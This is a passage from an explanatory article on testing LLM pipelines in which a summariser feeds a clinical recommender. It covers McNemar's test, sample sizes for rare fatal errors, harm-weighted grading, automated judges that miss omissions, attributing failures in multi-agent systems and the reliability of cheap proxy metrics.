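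McNemar's test uses only the cases that changed. If summarising made no difference, each of the 11 changed cases would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact probability of a split at least as uneven as seven to four is

p = 2 × (330 + 165 + 55 + 11 + 1) / 2¹¹ = 1,124 / 2,048 ≈ 0.55

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 7, 8, 9, 10 or 11 heads in 11 tosses. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time, so these 100 cases show neither that summarising does harm nor that it is harmless. The 95 per cent range for the true difference runs from about 3 points better to 9 points worse. If the true rates are 7 per cent of recommendations broken by summarising and 4 per cent repaired, the developer needs about 960 cases for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result.

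Some of the 11 changes may come from the random choice of tokens, so the developer should repeat the run on the source to see how many answers change by chance. If the developer repeats every run, each case should still count only once, for example by taking the majority answer, because ten runs on one chart provide less evidence than one run on each of ten charts. Similarly, several charts from one patient provide less evidence than the same number of charts from different patients.

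**Rare failures** need much larger samples. If a pipeline makes a fatal recommendation at rate q, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If 300 cases produce no failures, the upper limit q is still about 1 per cent, or 1,000 fatal recommendations in 100,000 cases. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 cases without a failure.

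Planted errors can make rare failures more practical to measure. Suppose 0.5 per cent of summaries in a large audit omit an important fact, and such an omission raises the recommender's error rate by 30 percentage points in the four-condition test. These omissions should then cause about 15 extra errors in every 10,000 cases (0.005 × 0.30 = 0.0015). The estimate assumes that natural omissions affect the recommender as much as planted ones, but it takes far less work than waiting for such rare failures to appear in an ordinary test.

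### Grading the recommendations

The grader should judge each recommendation against the source or the real outcome, without knowing which of the four inputs the recommender received. A document written by an expert isn't a safe substitute for the source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. A grader who treated those notes as the correct answer would have penalised a pipeline for correct output that differed from them.

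A simple error rate treats a fatal prescription and an unnecessary follow-up call as equal. To include harm, the grader can give each case a weight hᵢ, which is zero if the recommendation is correct, and calculate the average:

H = (1/n) · Σ hᵢ

Suppose an unnecessary call has a weight of 1 and amoxicillin for an allergic patient has a weight of 100. If the four repaired cases were all unnecessary calls, and the seven broken ones were six unnecessary calls and one amoxicillin prescription, summarising would raise the total harm by 102. Almost all of that increase comes from one case and depends on the choice of 100 as its weight rather than 10 or 1,000. A report should therefore also give the number of errors at each level of severity.

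Graders need written definitions of those levels. In work by Fox and colleagues, two language models that graded the importance of the same medical facts without definitions had a kappa of only 0.18. Kappa is 0 when graders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. With a written guide, kappa was 0.66, though this comparison used a different pair of models and a larger set of facts. Two clinicians later used the guide to grade different findings from Fox and colleagues' scribe audit. They gave the same grade as the models in 25 of 32 cases and were one level away in the other 7.

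The published result should also state exactly what counts as an error, since the review instruction had such a large effect in the scribe audit. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with human annotators and 192 summaries of conversations between people and an AI assistant. When a summary only had to mention every turn of the conversation, 29.7 per cent of the summaries were incomplete, compared with 73.4 per cent when it had to include every detail. Neither standard fits a recommender, which needs only some of the details, so a developer has to define completeness for the specific decision.

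### Automated judges that miss omissions

Human graders are expensive, so developers often have a language model compare each summary with its source. Fox and colleagues tested how well such judges detect omissions. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one complete note and one containing a single known error. Of the 495 pairs used in the main test, 293 had an omission and 202 had an added or altered statement.

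The team tried eight versions of an ordinary judge, varying whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it ran once or eight times. They measured how often each version scored the faulty note below the complete one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

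A working system has only one note to judge and no complete version for comparison. Under this condition, the best scoring judge flagged 8.3 per cent of the notes with omissions and 6.5 per cent of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Prompts that asked whether the note was complete, yes or no, raised detection to about 40 per cent, but the judge then also flagged about a third of the complete notes. Asking eight times, rewording the prompt and having a program search for a better prompt did not solve the problem.

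The judge was better at detecting omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This replaces a vague question about what is missing with specific ones, such as "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?"

| Method | Omissions detected | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge that gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
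| Separate steps for listing, grading and checking facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks facts, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The method with separate steps costs about $0.45 per note, about ten times as much as the single prompt, but it identifies the missing fact instead of returning only a score. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, they got only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a verdict on each fact.

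The way the system combines those verdicts also affects how many omissions it detects. In a smaller test, complete notes contained 95.3 per cent of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9 per cent. Flagging notes whose percentage fell below a threshold detected 7.6 per cent of the omissions, because one missing fact among nearly 40 changes a note's percentage very little. Using the same verdicts to flag any note that lacked a fact graded as critical detected 20.6 per cent, with the same rate of false alarms.

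Both methods still miss most omissions. They do worst when a note omits the main statement of a fact but mentions the fact elsewhere. The method with separate steps detected none of 57 such omissions, and the single prompt detected four. In most of these notes, the remaining mention was under a different heading, which a recommender may not read.

The results for ordinary judges also come from a model that had no room to reason before answering. With more room, one version's score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, and a judge from another model family detected about 20 per cent of omissions with few false alarms. Newer models may do better, but a developer should measure this with known omissions and also on real notes. On 261 notes from the scribe audit, the single prompt detected 85.1 per cent of the notes with omissions but flagged 44.2 per cent of those in which the audit had found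 no error. After the team adjusted the prompt's threshold to the real notes, the figures fell to 32.2 and 5.2 per cent.

A judge designed for omissions can't replace one that checks for false statements. The method with separate steps scored only 0.66 on added or altered content, because an invented sentence doesn't reduce the number of true facts in a note.

The four-condition test can reveal some omissions without anyone searching for them. If the recommender avoids amoxicillin when given the source but proposes it when given the summary, the change reveals that the summary left out the allergy. But this works only for the decisions the developer tests.

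### Tracing a failure to its stage

Outcome-only testing compares the final recommendation with the right answer and ignores the steps that led to it. It measures what users care about, and it works even if a company doesn't reveal how its product operates. But a developer can't use it to find what to repair, and it counts lucky answers as successes. In the 2,400 abdominal cases, a program that always answered "appendicitis" would have been right 40 per cent of the time.

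Zhan and colleagues argue that research agents need checks at each stage because a final score hides fabrications made along the way. But their own system for verifying claims also makes errors. It was right on 95.2 per cent of one standard set of facts but only 87.3 per cent of a set of scientific claims. If an agent makes hundreds of claims, the system could mislabel dozens of them.

In a pipeline of two stages, a developer can trace a failure by rerunning it with the inputs from the four-condition test. Suppose a recommendation based on the model's summary is wrong:

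| With the corrected summary | With the source | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | A mistake in the summary |
| Right | Wrong | A mistake in the summary, and trouble reading the full source |
| Wrong | Right | Something lost in shortening that the corrector missed |
| Wrong | Wrong | The recommender, or missing information in the source |

Each result needs several runs, because a model that is right only half the time can produce any of these patterns by chance.

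Errors are much harder to trace in longer pipelines. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, a 2025 paper, introduced the task of having a language model read the record of a failed run and name the responsible agent and step. It tested three methods: having the model read the whole record at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly narrow the record to the half it judged to contain the mistake.

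Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use that paper's definition of the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run. If Z(i) is 1 when the run still fails after someone corrects step i, and 0 when it succeeds, the decisive step is

i* = min{i : Z(i) = 0}

One method starts from the final failure and works backwards through the steps that supplied information to it. It marks where an error entered, where later steps repeated it and where an agent corrected it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same failed attempt. A language model then chooses, from at most four candidates, the step whose correction would most likely have prevented the failure.

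The method found the exact step in 32.8 per cent of 58 records from a hand-built system and 50.0 per cent of 126 records from automatically designed ones. It named the right agent in 74.1 per cent of the hand-built system's records and 66.7 per cent of the others. On the hand-built system, the improvement over the previous best method was two records. Reading the whole record at once found the right step in 5.2 and 15.9 per cent respectively, about as often as random guessing would. The method never reruns anything, so the model's prediction that a correction would have worked may be wrong.

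Complete records make errors easier to trace. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs with every agent's inputs, outputs and settings. With these full records, a tracing agent identified the right component in 65.9 per cent of runs and the right step in 30.3 per cent. With outputs alone, those figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. Letting the agent rerun the system from a suspected step raised its accuracy on steps only to 33.3 per cent. Developers who want to investigate failures later should therefore save the exact text passed at each hand-off, along with the prompts and model versions.

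The two studies can also assign different causes to the same failure. Suppose a summariser drops the penicillin allergy, and a separate checker compares the summary with the chart but approves it. Under Liao and colleagues' definition, the summariser is responsible, because correcting its step would have rescued the run. Chen and colleagues would choose the checker, because the pipeline could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Developers need to agree on a rule before they compare tracing results, and even then people will disagree about some cases. In the first round of labelling for *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the experts' agreement on the decisive step was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

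### Cheap proxies

A proxy is a quick measurement that a developer uses in place of a full test. Examples include the mutual information between a source and its summary, the effective retention of an agent's instructions, and the share of important facts that a summary keeps. The main argument for proxies is that full tests are expensive. Nushi and colleagues paid $1,850 for the complete set of human corrections and ratings for 1,000 captions, and clinicians' time costs far more than online workers' time. A team that changes its prompts every day can't afford a full test after every change.

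A good proxy also reveals problems that a small outcome test would miss. If a new summariser omits allergies from 3 per cent of summaries, up from 1 per cent with the old one, counting allergies directly will probably reveal the change long before anyone sees a wrong prescription. This kind of proxy works because the developer already knows that the fact being counted matters.

The pipeline of winners is the main evidence against choosing models by proxy alone. Checking the proxy beforehand might not have helped. Among the eight models that Bedi and colleagues tested alone, those with better scores for requesting tests also tended to make better diagnoses (rank correlation about 0.92, calculated from their published table). That correlation disappeared in the final test, where most systems combined different models. Eight models are a small sample, but the change suggests that a proxy that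 works well when one model does the whole job can fail once another model depends on its output.

A team should check a proxy on complete pipelines by running several combinations of summariser and recommender through both the proxy and the full four-condition test, then comparing the rankings. If the rankings agree, the team can use the proxy to discard weak versions during daily work and save the full test for versions it might release. A new recommender can need different facts from the summary than the old one did, so the team has to repeat the comparison whenever it replaces either model.
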